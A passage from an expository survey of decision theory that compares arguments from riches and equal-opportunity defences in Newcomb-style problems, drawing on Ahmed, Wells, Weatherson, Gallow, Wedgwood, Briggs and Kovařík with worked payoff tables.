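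In Ahmed's version, a neurosurgeon named Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain before the 2008 American presidential election. Jones votes by pressing button M for McCain or button O for Obama. A brain pattern called N* always occurs a few seconds before he decides to press M, though it can occur without leading to that decision. If the chip detects N*, Black will make Jones choose Obama. But Jones intends all along to vote for Obama, N* never occurs, and Black does nothing. Ahmed changes this case, F1, in three steps.

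| Case | What Black does if the chip detects N* | What Ahmed infers about Jones |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Makes Jones choose Obama | He has no opportunity to vote for McCain |
| F2 | Nothing, since he can only watch | He has an opportunity to vote for McCain |
| F3 | Reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama | He has an opportunity to press M, but none to record a vote for McCain |
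| F4 | Reprograms a payment machine so that both buttons pay $1,000,000 extra | He has an opportunity to press M, but none to press M without getting the million |

In F1, Jones can vote for McCain only if N* occurs and Black doesn't interfere with his choice, but Black has arranged to interfere whenever N* occurs. In F2, recording Jones's brain leaves him with the same opportunities he would have had without the chip. In F3, Black prevents a recorded vote for McCain, as in F1, but Jones is free to press either button, as in F2.

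F4 keeps the structure of F3 but replaces votes with money. Pressing O normally pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, and Jones knows about Black's plan. He presses O, N* has not occurred, and he gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which M corresponds to taking one box and O to taking both. CDT recommends O, because whether the chip detects N* is settled before Jones chooses. EDT recommends M as long as Jones thinks N* occurs in fewer than 99.9% of cases where someone presses O.

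Ahmed then argues that if Jones could have pressed M, and could not have done so without getting the million, he had an opportunity to get it. In that case, Jones can't excuse getting only $1,000 by saying that no more was ever available. Ahmed defends only the conditional conclusion that if Black removes Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain in F1, then the two-boxer in F4 had an opportunity to make $1,000,000.

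A causal theorist might deny that Jones could have pressed M in F4, since the necessary brain pattern never occurred. Ahmed replies that Jones could have waited and pressed M later, and that one's own brain may not remove an opportunity the way outside interference does. He also describes a version in which N* is only very likely to come before a decision to press M, so nothing strictly rules that decision out. Denying that Jones could press M would also be awkward for a causal theorist, because Jones would then have no decision for CDT to evaluate.

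In the formal version of the argument, having an opportunity for something means being able to realise an outcome in which it holds, rather than being able to guarantee it. This definition answers a further objection, that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. The objection is that someone can toss a coin, and can't ensure that he tosses it without getting heads, but it doesn't follow that he can ensure heads. The coin-tosser is no counterexample, because he does have an opportunity for tails in the formal sense.

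The causal theorist would do better to reject the claim about F1. She can say that Jones has an opportunity to do something if one of his options would have led to it, holding fixed whatever his choice does not cause. Ahmed calls this a C-opportunity. In F4, N* has not occurred, so neither button would have brought Jones a million. But N* has not occurred in F1 either, so Black is not interfering, and if Jones had chosen McCain, his vote would have counted. The causal theorist should therefore say that Jones could have voted for McCain in F1 and F3, and that in F4 he could have pressed M but would not have got the million. Ahmed accepts that this position is consistent and that his conditional does not refute it.

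The position requires an unusual notion of opportunity. Ahmed imagines that Black shuts Jones in a room whose only door has a combination lock with 100 million settings. Jones knows how to enter each sequence of digits, and if he entered the right one, the door would open. He therefore has a C-opportunity to leave, though hardly anyone would say he is free to go. A causal theorist could add that a real opportunity requires knowing which option would work, but she would be changing her definition to fit the case.

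Ahmed also doubts that lacking a C-opportunity is always an excuse. In Frankfurt's original story, Black waits until Jones has made up his mind and intervenes only if Jones has chosen wrongly. Jones then has no C-opportunity to vote for McCain, but if he votes wholeheartedly for Obama, he still seems responsible. In a case from William MacAskill, the opaque box contains either nothing or a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame anyone who takes both boxes. A two-boxer will answer that she is no more to blame than if the opaque box had been empty for some other reason. The high stakes make her answer sound callous, but they don't show that it is mistaken.

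### A fair coin and a light

Wells agrees that there is some connection between doing well and choosing well, and he looks for games that show it fairly. In the simplest game, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who buy it lose $2,000. Both groups find the cheque half the time, so the best explanation of the gap in earnings is that buying the box is foolish.

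Another game, Newcomb Coin Toss, adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it, and then sets the light as follows:

| | Predictor expects her to take it for free | Predictor expects her to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A second coin toss decides |
| Invoice in the box | A second coin toss decides | Light off |

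The player may look at the light for free before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose Eva looks, and for simplicity suppose that the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, buying the box would show that the predictor expected her to buy it, and the light could then be on only if the box held the cheque. If she took it for free, the chance of a cheque would be two in three. EDT's values are:

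Light on: V(buy) = $3,000

Light on: V(free) = 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667

If the light is off, taking the box for free would show that it held the invoice, while buying it would leave a one-in-three chance of the cheque:

Light off: V(buy) = 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667

Light off: V(free) = −$4,000

Eva would therefore buy the box whatever she saw. Before she looks, though, her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box, so she expects to lose $2,000 by buying it and gain $1,000 by taking it for free. She knows that looking would lead her to buy, so she pays the $2,000 fee to prevent this. She then takes the box for free and, after the fee, gains $4,000 half the time and loses $6,000 the other half, an average loss of $1,000 a month.

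Casey looks at the light and then takes the box for free, because that leaves her $3,000 better off than buying it, whatever the box contains. She gains $1,000 a month on average. Wells concludes that this game supports a sound argument from riches against EDT. The coin favors neither player, and neither does the predictor, since it foresees that both will end up taking the box for free.

An earlier version of the idea, which Wells calls Viewcomb, would not have worked. In it, Newcomb players can look into the opaque box for free but must pay not to look. With a 90% reliable predictor, an evidential theorist would pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing what was inside. If the fee were small, she would still end up richer than a causal theorist, despite her seemingly absurd choice, because the predictor fills her box more often. Newcomb Coin Toss removes that advantage.

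A defender of EDT can object that Eva loses money only because she can't commit to a plan in advance. If she could commit to saving the fee and then taking the box for free, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells agrees, and imagines her writing both decisions on a card for a proxy to carry out while she watches from a soundproof cell. Without a proxy, Eva doubts that she would carry out the plan, so Wells does not count it as one of her options.

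Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that odd results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so that can't explain why she does better than Eva. He also thinks that a theory's good advice in a game with a proxy does not excuse its bad advice in a game without one. He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result counts against no theory in particular if agents must bind themselves to avoid it whichever theory they follow, but this doesn't apply here because agents who follow CDT avoid the bad result without binding themselves.

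### Ahmed's reply to Wells

Ahmed answered in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), which defends EDT on three grounds. The first is that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which followers of EDT have the same opportunities as followers of CDT and end up poorer. As Weatherson explains, Eva and Casey start with different evidence: Eva knows that she will use EDT when she sees the light, and Casey knows that she will use CDT. This difference matters to the decision about the fee, so Ahmed does not accept that they face the same decision. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, agree with him on this point.

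Ahmed's second ground is that Wells's example can yield four different decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all four, though they typically have better opportunities. One way to get four problems is to separate the two stages. At the first stage, if both players are sure they would buy the box after looking, CDT and EDT both recommend paying the fee. If both are sure they would take it for free, neither theory recommends paying. The players do equally well in each of these two problems.

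The other two problems begin when the player has seen the light, on or off. The averages for players who look, with a perfect predictor, are:

| | Follower of EDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 (25% of games) | $2,667 (75% of games) |
| Light off | −$3,667 (75% of games) | −$4,000 (25% of games) |
| All games | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

The follower of EDT does $333 better whether the light is on or off, yet $3,000 worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox again, but with the sides reversed, because here an evidential theorist can point to the strata while a causal theorist prefers the overall figures. The causal theorist can also use the opportunity defence in each stratum, because a lit box always holds the cheque for someone who follows EDT but only two-thirds of the time for someone who follows CDT.

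The third ground is another case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) also describes two situations in which CDT leads an agent to give up money voluntarily. In the first, a single choice produces an expected loss. The second extends this to a Dutch book, a series of transactions that guarantees her an overall loss. Such results would mean that CDT has no general advantage in fair games, but they would not make Eva's fee any more sensible.

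Weatherson objects that Ahmed's first ground also applies to Newcomb's problem, where the players have different beliefs because a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer an empty one. If different beliefs make a comparison unfair, the argument from riches fails in Newcomb's problem, the case one-boxers designed it for.

However, Eva and Casey can begin Newcomb's problem with the same probabilities, including the probability that the box is full given each choice, and diverge only as they decide, whereas in Wells's game they disagree from the start about what will happen if they don't pay. Ahmed can therefore treat the two games differently without contradicting himself. But Eva's pessimistic forecast comes entirely from knowing that she will follow EDT. Counting that forecast as part of her circumstances means treating the theory's later advice as bad luck, which a critic of EDT has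 no reason to do.

### Evidential theorists who never see the big prize

Weatherson offers a different game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A fair coin lands where the player can see it and a predictor called Demon cannot. The player then says "Up" or "Down", and Demon guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, Demon has foreseen her whole plan, meaning what she will say after heads and what she will say after tails. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

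| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible player says Up, and everyone knows this. The theories can disagree only after tails. If Demon expects her to say Up after tails too, then hearing Up tells it nothing about the coin. It therefore guesses at random, and it does the same if she surprises it. If Demon expects her to say Down after tails, it takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails. Her expected payoffs after tails are then:

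| | Demon expected Up after tails | Demon expected Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| She says Up | 34 | 40 |
| She says Down | 22 | 44 |

Demon has almost certainly predicted the player's choice correctly, so EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends Down. Causal theories disagree here because each option is better under a different prediction. Weatherson groups them into four families. Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would choose Down. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either. For Joyce, the answer depends on how likely the player initially thinks she is to choose each option. Gallow and several others recommend Up, which is 12 better if Demon expected Up and only 4 worse if it expected Down.

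Followers of EDT get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Followers of Gallow's theory always say Up, so Demon always guesses at random, and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. Both kinds of player expect to say Up after heads, and they have the same beliefs when they see tails. Different evidence therefore can't explain their different choices here, although Ahmed said it did in Wells's game.

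But the follower of EDT does better after tails, by 44 to 34, and that is the only case where the players choose differently. She does worse after heads, where both say Up, because Demon knows she would have said Down after tails. That lets it recognise her heads, so she never gets a chance at the 400. She could fairly say that she is poorer only because the game offered her less. If she uses this opportunity defence, she can hardly deny it to a two-boxer.

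Weatherson is criticising the argument from riches, not EDT itself. He replaces the 400 with an unknown amount, x. For any x above zero, both theories give the same advice as before, but followers of Gallow's theory end up richer only if (108 + x) ÷ 4 is more than 42, that is, if x is above 60. So the size of a prize for heads determines which theory has the richer followers, even though it is irrelevant to what to do after tails. Greene (2018) likewise holds in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the riches of evidential theorists in Newcomb problems do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise.

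Weatherson allows for people who judge an act by the plan it belongs to, and gives Levinstein and Soares as examples. A player who could choose her whole plan before the coin landed would pick Up both times when the prize is 400. She can consistently appeal to the 127, because she thinks the value of the whole plan should still guide her after she sees tails.

### Which players face the same choice?

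Requiring equal opportunity rules out some comparisons that nobody would defend. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT group eats better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Similarly, most people who fly first class are rich, but buying a first-class ticket does not make them rich.

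The disagreement is over which players face the same choice. Schwarz counts two choices as the same only if all the relevant facts outside the players' control are the same. On this view, players with a full box face a different choice from players with an empty one, and within each group two-boxers earn $1,000 more. Ahmed groups players by what they know when they choose. All players in Newcomb's problem know the same things, so they form a single group, in which one-boxers earn far more.

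Functional decision theorists group players even more broadly. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, but FDT recommends taking one. FDT's followers usually see a million dollars and take it, while everyone else usually sees an empty box. Ahmed can say that people who see different things do not face the same choice. FDT's followers look more successful only if players who see a full box belong in the same group as players who see an empty one.

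In a bet that Schwarz takes from Arntzenius, the result of comparing earnings depends on whether people are grouped by their information. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the player bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If she follows EDT, she loses 70 cents a game on average, while someone who always bets on the Yankees, as Schwarz says CDT recommends, gains 70 cents. Both have the same teams and odds, but given what the predictor has told her, the Red Sox bet has the better expected return, and Ahmed counts only returns that a player can foresee from her own evidence.

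Schwarz objects that measuring success by returns conditional on the player's evidence just applies EDT's own standard. He admits that he has no neutral argument for his own grouping either, and concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019), a fictional two-boxer tries to equalise opportunities with a formula, but she too has to say whose circumstances both players should face. The demand for equal opportunities is neutral in the abstract, but it does not settle Newcomb's problem until someone defines an opportunity, and the existing definitions depend on which decision theory one accepts.

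Isaacs and Levinstein present a case in which one way of counting is much harder to defend. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory of the first round before the second. The light is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too, and he knows he will always decide the same way. If he doesn't pay, seeing red makes him 90% confident of torture. If he pays, the light he sees may be red only because he paid earlier, so it is weaker evidence. His confidence falls to about 87% in a version that also varies the brightness of the lights to avoid a dispute about how memory loss affects probabilities. EDT therefore recommends paying if he dreads torture enough for the difference to outweigh a dollar.

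Paying does not affect the coin. The kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as they torture people who refuse, and payers end up with less money. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar. Payers look better off only if we count each sighting of a red light instead of each person, because they cause extra red lights to be shown to people whom the kidnappers will release.

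## Putting two choosers in the same long run

A two-boxer who complains that the predictor offered her less should be able to say what an equal offer would have been. Gallow looks for an exact answer in a conversation after a game show between Erica, who took one box and won a million dollars, and Chloe, who took both and won a thousand. Chloe thinks it would be too drastic to deny any connection between rational choice and money, since the point of the game is to win money. But she wants a connection that gives Erica no credit for having had a full box.

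Both sides agree to compare average winnings, because a single result may be luck. If a player faces the same choice in enough games, her average winnings are almost certain to be close to her expected winnings. But the two sides disagree about which series of games, or "long run", to imagine.

### Four averages and two ways to pair them

Chloe first proposes that both players should face full and empty boxes in the same proportions, given by the unconditional probability of each state. This is CDT's formula. Erica replies that the unconditional probability depends on how likely the player is to take one box. If that likelihood is q, the box is full with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is 90% for someone sure to take one box and 10% for someone sure to take both. Chloe therefore has to specify whose long run the players are to share. She writes:

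CER(A given B) = Σ P(K given B) × V(A and K)

CER stands for "Chloe-expected return". The sum runs over the states K, and V is the money that option A would bring in each state. CER(A given B) is therefore what A would earn, on average, in the long run that a player expects to face when she chooses B. In Newcomb's problem, CER(one box given one box) and CER(both given both) are EDT's values, $900,000 and $101,000. The other two averages are:

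CER(both given one box) = 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

CER(one box given both) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $100,000

Erica and Chloe accept all four figures, but they pair them differently:

| | A is irrational if the alternative, B, satisfies | Result in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Erica | CER(B given B) > CER(A given A) | Two-boxing is irrational, because $900,000 > $101,000 |
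| Chloe | CER(B given A) > CER(A given A) | One-boxing is irrational, because $901,000 > $900,000 |

The same four amounts came up for a player who might act against the disposition the predictor had studied, and each camp paired them there as it does here. Both camps accept the predictor's record and the arithmetic. Chloe prefers her pairing because it gives both players equally full boxes, so Erica looks for a game in which that pairing causes trouble.

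### Two doors, both wrong

In the door game, a player opens either a black door or a white one. If the predictor expects her to open the black door, it leaves $100 behind the white one, and if it expects white, it leaves the money behind the black one. It is 80% reliable. Someone who opens the black door can expect these averages:

CER(black given black) = 0.2 × $100 = $20

CER(white given black) = 0.8 × $100 = $80

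By Chloe's rule, opening the black door is irrational, because the white door would earn $60 more in the same long run. The doors are symmetrical, so opening the white one is irrational too. Erica's rule permits opening either door, since each earns $20 in its own long run. The philosopher William Harper accepted that a player in this position has no rational choice, but Chloe would prefer to avoid that conclusion.

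She remembers that whenever she leaned towards the black door, the money seemed more likely to be behind the white one, and vice versa. In the end she was evenly torn and simply picked. Brian Skyrms, and later Arntzenius and Joyce, developed versions of CDT around this kind of deliberation. Their agent keeps raising the probability of whichever act looks better until no further change would be an improvement, a state called deliberative equilibrium. In Newcomb's problem the equilibrium is certainty of taking both boxes, and in the door game it is a 50% probability of choosing each door.

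So Chloe now judges strategies, which assign a probability to each act. She calls a strategy irrational if another strategy would earn more in the long run faced by a player who follows the first. If a player follows the 50/50 strategy, the money will be behind each door half the time. In that long run, a rival who opens the black door with probability b would average 50b + 50(1 − b), which is $50 whatever b is. No rival seems to beat the 50/50 strategy, but any uneven strategy loses to one that always picks the door it opens less often.

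But Chloe herself would not average $50. The show bans coins and dice, so something in her brain must decide which door she opens, and the predictor has scanned her brain. If it can predict which door she will open, she opens the right one only 20% of the time and averages $20. Somebody who always opened the black door would average $50 in the same long run, so the 50/50 strategy fails Chloe's test as well.

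Chloe then works out what went wrong. If a player opens the black door with frequency b, the money is behind it with frequency 0.2b + 0.8(1 − b), or 0.8 − 0.6b. This frequency and the predictor's reliability together determine b. So if the money is behind each door half the time in a long run, a predictable player must open each door half the time. If someone who always opened the black door replaced that player in the same run, the predictor would be right only half the time.

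Newcomb's problem has the same feature. A two-boxer in Erica's long run would find a full box, and so prove the predictor wrong, in 90% of her games. No predictable two-boxer earns $901,000 on average. Erica concludes that equalising opportunities was a confused idea from the start, because it always compares a predictable player with an unpredictable one. If fairness requires both players to be predictable, her own pairing is the fair one.

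She is right that two predictable players who choose differently cannot share a long run. But the $901,000 can also be understood without a second player, as what Erica would have averaged if she had taken both boxes in each of her own games, with their contents unchanged. Chloe can still use the figure this way, but she then relies on a comparison that holds the past fixed, and equal opportunity no longer gives her an independent reason to prefer that comparison.

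### The envelope with a sure $20

Before giving up on a shared long run, Chloe tries supposing that she is unpredictable too. She ignores any correlation between what a player does and where the money is, and calculates an "unpredictable expected return":

UER(S* given S) = Σ P(K given S) × Σ P(A given S*) × V(A and K)

The first sum runs over states and the second over acts. S is the strategy whose long run we are considering, and S* is any strategy that someone might follow in that long run. Chloe now calls S irrational if some S* has a higher unpredictable return than S. In the door game, every strategy has an unpredictable return of $50 in the 50/50 player's long run, so the 50/50 strategy passes this test. With two options, the strategies that pass are exactly the equilibria of Skyrms's theory.

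Erica tests the idea on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected her to take X. The predictor is 90% reliable. If the player takes X with probability x, X contains the money with probability 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x), or 0.9 − 0.8x. The envelopes are equally attractive when this probability is 20%, which happens when x is 7/8.

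Taking X seven times in eight therefore passes Chloe's test. Always taking Y fails it, because in that long run X contains $100 nine times out of ten and seems to be worth $90. If Chloe and Erica play these two strategies many times, they average:

Chloe: 7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25

Erica: $20

Chloe would like to say that she did as well as anyone could have in her long run, but she soon admits that this is false, because she could have taken Y every time. It would be true only if the predictor were bad at predicting her choices, and she knows it isn't. The opportunity defence doesn't help her either, because the $20 was available in every game she played.

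*Tournament Decision Theory*, a paper that develops a rival to both CDT and EDT, describes a case of Ahmed's with a similar lesson. Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Aleppo or Damascus and waits for him in the predicted city. Surviving is worth 1,000 and dying is worth 0. For a fee of 1, the traveller can let a magic coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict the coin. Under EDT, using the coin is worth 499 and choosing either city directly is worth about 0. But a traveller in deliberative equilibrium values each city at 500, as if his indecision were as hard to predict as the coin, so he saves the fee and almost certainly dies. Schwarz likewise finds Skyrms's model implausible when somebody can predict how an agent's indecision will end.

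### Measuring what a choice adds

Chloe's last proposal lets each player keep her own long run. Instead of asking how much money a player ends up with there, she asks how much the player loses by not choosing the alternative:

CL(A) = CER(B given A) − CER(A given A)

She calls an option irrational if this "Chloe loss" is greater than the alternative's. A negative loss is a gain.

| Game and option | Average winnings | What the alternative would have won | Loss |
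|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, one box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb, both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

This rule recommends taking both boxes. It permits either door, because a player can't avoid losing $60. In the envelope game it recommends X, which Erica finds silly, since people who take Y end up with twice as much money. Chloe answers that Erica's long run had $90 available and she wasted $70 of it, whereas her own had only $20 and she wasted $10. In Newcomb's problem, Erica had $901,000 available and left $1,000 behind, while Chloe had $101,000 and took it all. Chloe wants to judge choices the way we judge an heir's investments, without regard to the size of the fortune he inherited.

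As a compromise, Erica suggests measuring how much each player's fortune changes when she chooses. Erica's rose by a million dollars and Chloe's by a thousand. Chloe then imagines that the predictor had paid the contents of the opaque box into the player's bank account the day before, so the player only has to decide whether to take the $1,000. Erica would refuse it in that version too, but her fortune wouldn't change. They agree that the two versions should get the same verdict, so the compromise fails. But the example doesn't count against Erica's original measure, because her total wealth is the same in both versions.

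Erica's final complaint is that she gave up the thousand to get the million. Chloe replies that giving it up got Erica nothing, since the predictor could have made all its forecasts for the whole long run before the first game. Erica concedes the point about causation but still thinks she deserves credit for the millions, because leaving the thousand behind is evidence that they are there. They end the conversation disagreeing about what it means to earn money.

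The envelope game also remains a problem for Chloe. She abandoned her previous proposal because it left her with $11.25 when she could have taken $20 every time. Her new one leaves her with $10, and she could still have taken the $20. Her only reply is that taking Y would have been a worse waste, which won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept her measure of waste.

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow gives a reason to prefer a rule of this kind to standard CDT. An act can give the agent news about what the world has already provided and news about how much the act will improve on it. EDT responds to both and CDT to neither, but Gallow thinks an agent should respond only to news about improvement. Standard CDT recommends X to a player who thinks her chance of taking X is below 7/8, and Y if she thinks it is above 7/8. The advice may therefore change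 once she becomes confident that she will follow it. Gallow objects that she could have foreseen this evidence, so a good theory would take it into account before making a recommendation.

Following the rule can cost an agent far more than it does in the envelope case. In another case from *Tournament Decision Theory*, a predictor who expected the agent to choose box A put $10,000 in it. If it expected box B, it put $1,000 in B and had already paid a million dollars into the agent's bank account. Choosing A adds $10,000 and choosing B adds $1,000, so on Chloe's measure the agent should choose A, even though people who choose B are about a million dollars richer. The paper defends this result by arguing that only a wish for good news about things outside the agent's control could make B the sole permissible choice. An evidential theorist will accept that description of the motive and still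 choose B.

### Comparing options only within a state

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, reaches the same results for pairs of options by a different route. When Frodo wishes in *The Lord of the Rings* that his troubles had not come in his lifetime, Gandalf replies that people can only decide "what to do with the time that is given us". Wedgwood takes this time to be the state, meaning everything about the situation that the agent cannot affect. Her decision should depend only on how her options compare within that state, not on whether the state is pleasant or nasty.

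An agent who doesn't know which state she is in may therefore compare the difference between her options in one state with the difference in another, but not the value of one option in a good state with the value of another option in a bad state. The argument that a million dollars is better than a thousand breaks this rule, because it compares one-boxing when the box is full with two-boxing when it is empty.

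CDT already obeys the rule, because adding the same amount to both options in one state raises both scores equally. The million in Newcomb's problem is such an addition, since a full box makes each option worth a million dollars more. Under EDT, the same addition can change the recommendation, because the state has a different probability conditional on each act.

Wedgwood combines this feature of CDT with the conditional probabilities of EDT. For two options, he sets a benchmark in each state halfway between their values. An option's "comparative value" in that state is how far it is above or below the benchmark. He then averages each option's comparative values, weighting each state by its probability given that the agent chooses that option. One-boxing scores −$500 and two-boxing +$500, whatever is in the box. Each score is half the Chloe loss with the sign reversed, so the two rules always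 agree about a pair of options.

David Barnett's graded ratifiability also agrees with them. Neither door meets Jeffrey's requirement of ratification, and neither envelope does either. Barnett makes ratifiability a matter of degree, based on how much better or worse than the alternative each option looks once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. Chloe's loss measures this same difference.

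Wedgwood's principle excludes EDT without assuming CDT, which he rejects. But it does assume that what an agent cannot affect should never count for or against an option, and one-boxers deny this.

Wedgwood's own example shows that others may hesitate too. If a predictor expects the player to take the left box, it puts $100 in that box and $120 in the right one. If it expects her to take the right box, it puts $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right. The predictor is almost never wrong, so nearly everyone who takes the left box gets $100 and nearly everyone who takes the right gets $500. Wedgwood recommends the left box, because those who take it would have got only $20 more from the other box, while those who take the right would have got $500 more. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

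### When there is a third option

All these rules become harder to apply with more than two options. Gallow describes a game with three boxes, P, Q and R. The predictor puts $50 in R if it expects the player to choose P, $100 in Q if it expects R, and $150 in P if it expects Q. It is right 80% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two boxes. Comparing losses in pairs puts P ahead of Q by $115, Q ahead of R by $80, and R ahead of P by $15. Barnett acknowledges that his theory leads to such circular preferences. Gallow considers them irrational and drops the weakest preference, which leaves P first.

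Wedgwood scores all the options together, so he has to choose a benchmark for each state. The average value of the available options seems a natural choice, but it allows an absurd option to change the ranking of sensible ones. Consider Andy Egan's psychopath button, which kills all psychopaths. The agent would like them dead unless she is one herself, and she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press it. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a blog post, adds a terrible third option, X, which is no evidence about whether she is a psychopath. Pressing and not pressing then score as follows:

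| | Utility if she is a psychopath | Utility if she is not | Score without X | Score with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 | −45 | +10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 | not available | below zero |

Without X, she should not press the button. Adding X lowers the benchmark so much in the state where she is a psychopath that pressing looks good by comparison. Wedgwood's remedy is to exclude options that no sensible person would take seriously, including every dominated option, before calculating the benchmark. This excludes X, which is worse than not pressing in both states.

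The blog post objects that a dominated option can come out best on Wedgwood's own measure. In its example, an agent chooses among a red button, a green button and neither, and expects her twin to make the same choice. Pressing neither always pays $60, and the green button never pays more than $55. Yet the green button scores −30, the red one −35 and pressing neither −40, because the red button would have paid $200 to an agent whose twin pressed neither. Excluding dominated options in advance removes the green button but doesn't explain why it scored best. It also removes one-boxing from Newcomb's problem, so the comparison within states plays no part in rejecting it.

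R.A. Briggs got around the remedy by adding a state with a negligible probability in which X is slightly better than the other options. X is then no longer dominated, so Wedgwood has to keep it and the ranking changes again. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives an example in which making an option worse by less than a mosquito bite would turn it from the required choice into one the agent must not consider.

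Briggs also argues that these failures are not peculiar to Wedgwood. *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’* opens by treating a decision rule as a voting rule in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves. Suppose that each self ranks the options by their returns in the long run of the option it chose. *Tournament Decision Theory* restates two requirements and reports Briggs's proof that no rule can always meet both. The first is that if every self considers one option at least as good as another, and some self considers it better, it should rank higher. The second is that the ranking of two options should depend only on the judgements of the two selves who chose them. Wedgwood rejects the first requirement, since his approach considers only how strongly each self favours the option it chose.

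*Tournament Decision Theory* proves that if a rule scores each option using these conditional returns alone, and a third option must never alter the ranking of the other two, the ranking can depend only on CER(A given A) and CER(B given B), the figures that Erica compares. The paper therefore gives up overall scores and compares options in pairs by Chloe's measure. It then picks winners from those comparisons as a sports league might, and an option that beats all the others is the only permissible choice. Two-boxers who rely on conditional returns must therefore accept that an option they reject can affect which of the others they should choose.

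## Comparability once the agent's model is fixed

Gallow's Erica and Chloe agree on every average in Newcomb's problem but disagree about what to choose. In a comment on *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*, Vojta Kovařík offers a definition of comparability under which two such people would not disagree about fairness. Kovařík holds that counterfactuals belong to a person's mental model of the world, not to the world itself. Two scenarios are comparable, relative to a model M and a series of observations o, if M allows both and neither conflicts with o.

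On this definition, comparability requires uncertainty. A player who has not looked into the opaque box can compare a scenario in which it is full with one in which it is empty. Once she has seen a million dollars in it, she can't, because an empty box conflicts with o. The uncertainty can also be about mathematics. Kovařík knows a formula for π but has not worked out its sixth digit, and so is happy to reason about that digit being 7. It is actually 9, or 2 if one starts counting after the decimal point. Comparability depends on the model a person is using, even if her knowledge supports conclusions she has not drawn.

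Leong's first question is easy to answer in these terms. The agent's model leaves open whether she will take the box worth 5 or the box worth 10. Both choices are possible and fit what she has seen, so they are comparable. Kovařík admits that the case looks more suspicious if the model also includes the fact that she always maximises utility, since she then can't take the 5. Kovařík thinks most people would quietly drop that fact if asked to imagine her taking the 5.

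Kovařík traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to two different models. Typical readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, picture a follower of CDT who could think the matter over, decide to take one box and find the million. Typical followers of CDT picture a world in which people like themselves find the box empty and one-boxers find it full. The scenarios are therefore comparable for the forum's readers but not for the followers of CDT. Leong thought this described both sides' thinking accurately.

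It does describe the onlooker's dispute over whether one person's full box counts against another person's empty one. It fits a deliberating causal theorist less well. If the predictor is 90% reliable, she can assign a nonzero probability to each of the four outcomes, including the one where she takes one box and finds the million. She needs no special model to object to EDT, because she objects to the probabilities it uses, and a definition about what is possible doesn't affect those.

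### One model, three answers

Suppose that followers of all three theories share a model that contains only possibilities and their probabilities. It could be the table that earlier described both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, where the four combinations of act and state had probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%. None of these is zero. As long as the agent hasn't worked out what she will do, every scenario that any of the theories constructs is possible in the model, so all three satisfy Kovařík's definition. They still weight the states differently:

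| | Chance of a full box (one box / both boxes) | Chance of having no lesion (abstain / smoke) |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| CDT | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| FDT | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% |

This implies, in answer to Leong's third question, that an abstainer without the lesion and a smoker with it are comparable in the model-relative sense. Anyone who rejects EDT's advice to abstain therefore needs a reason other than that the two are not comparable in this sense.

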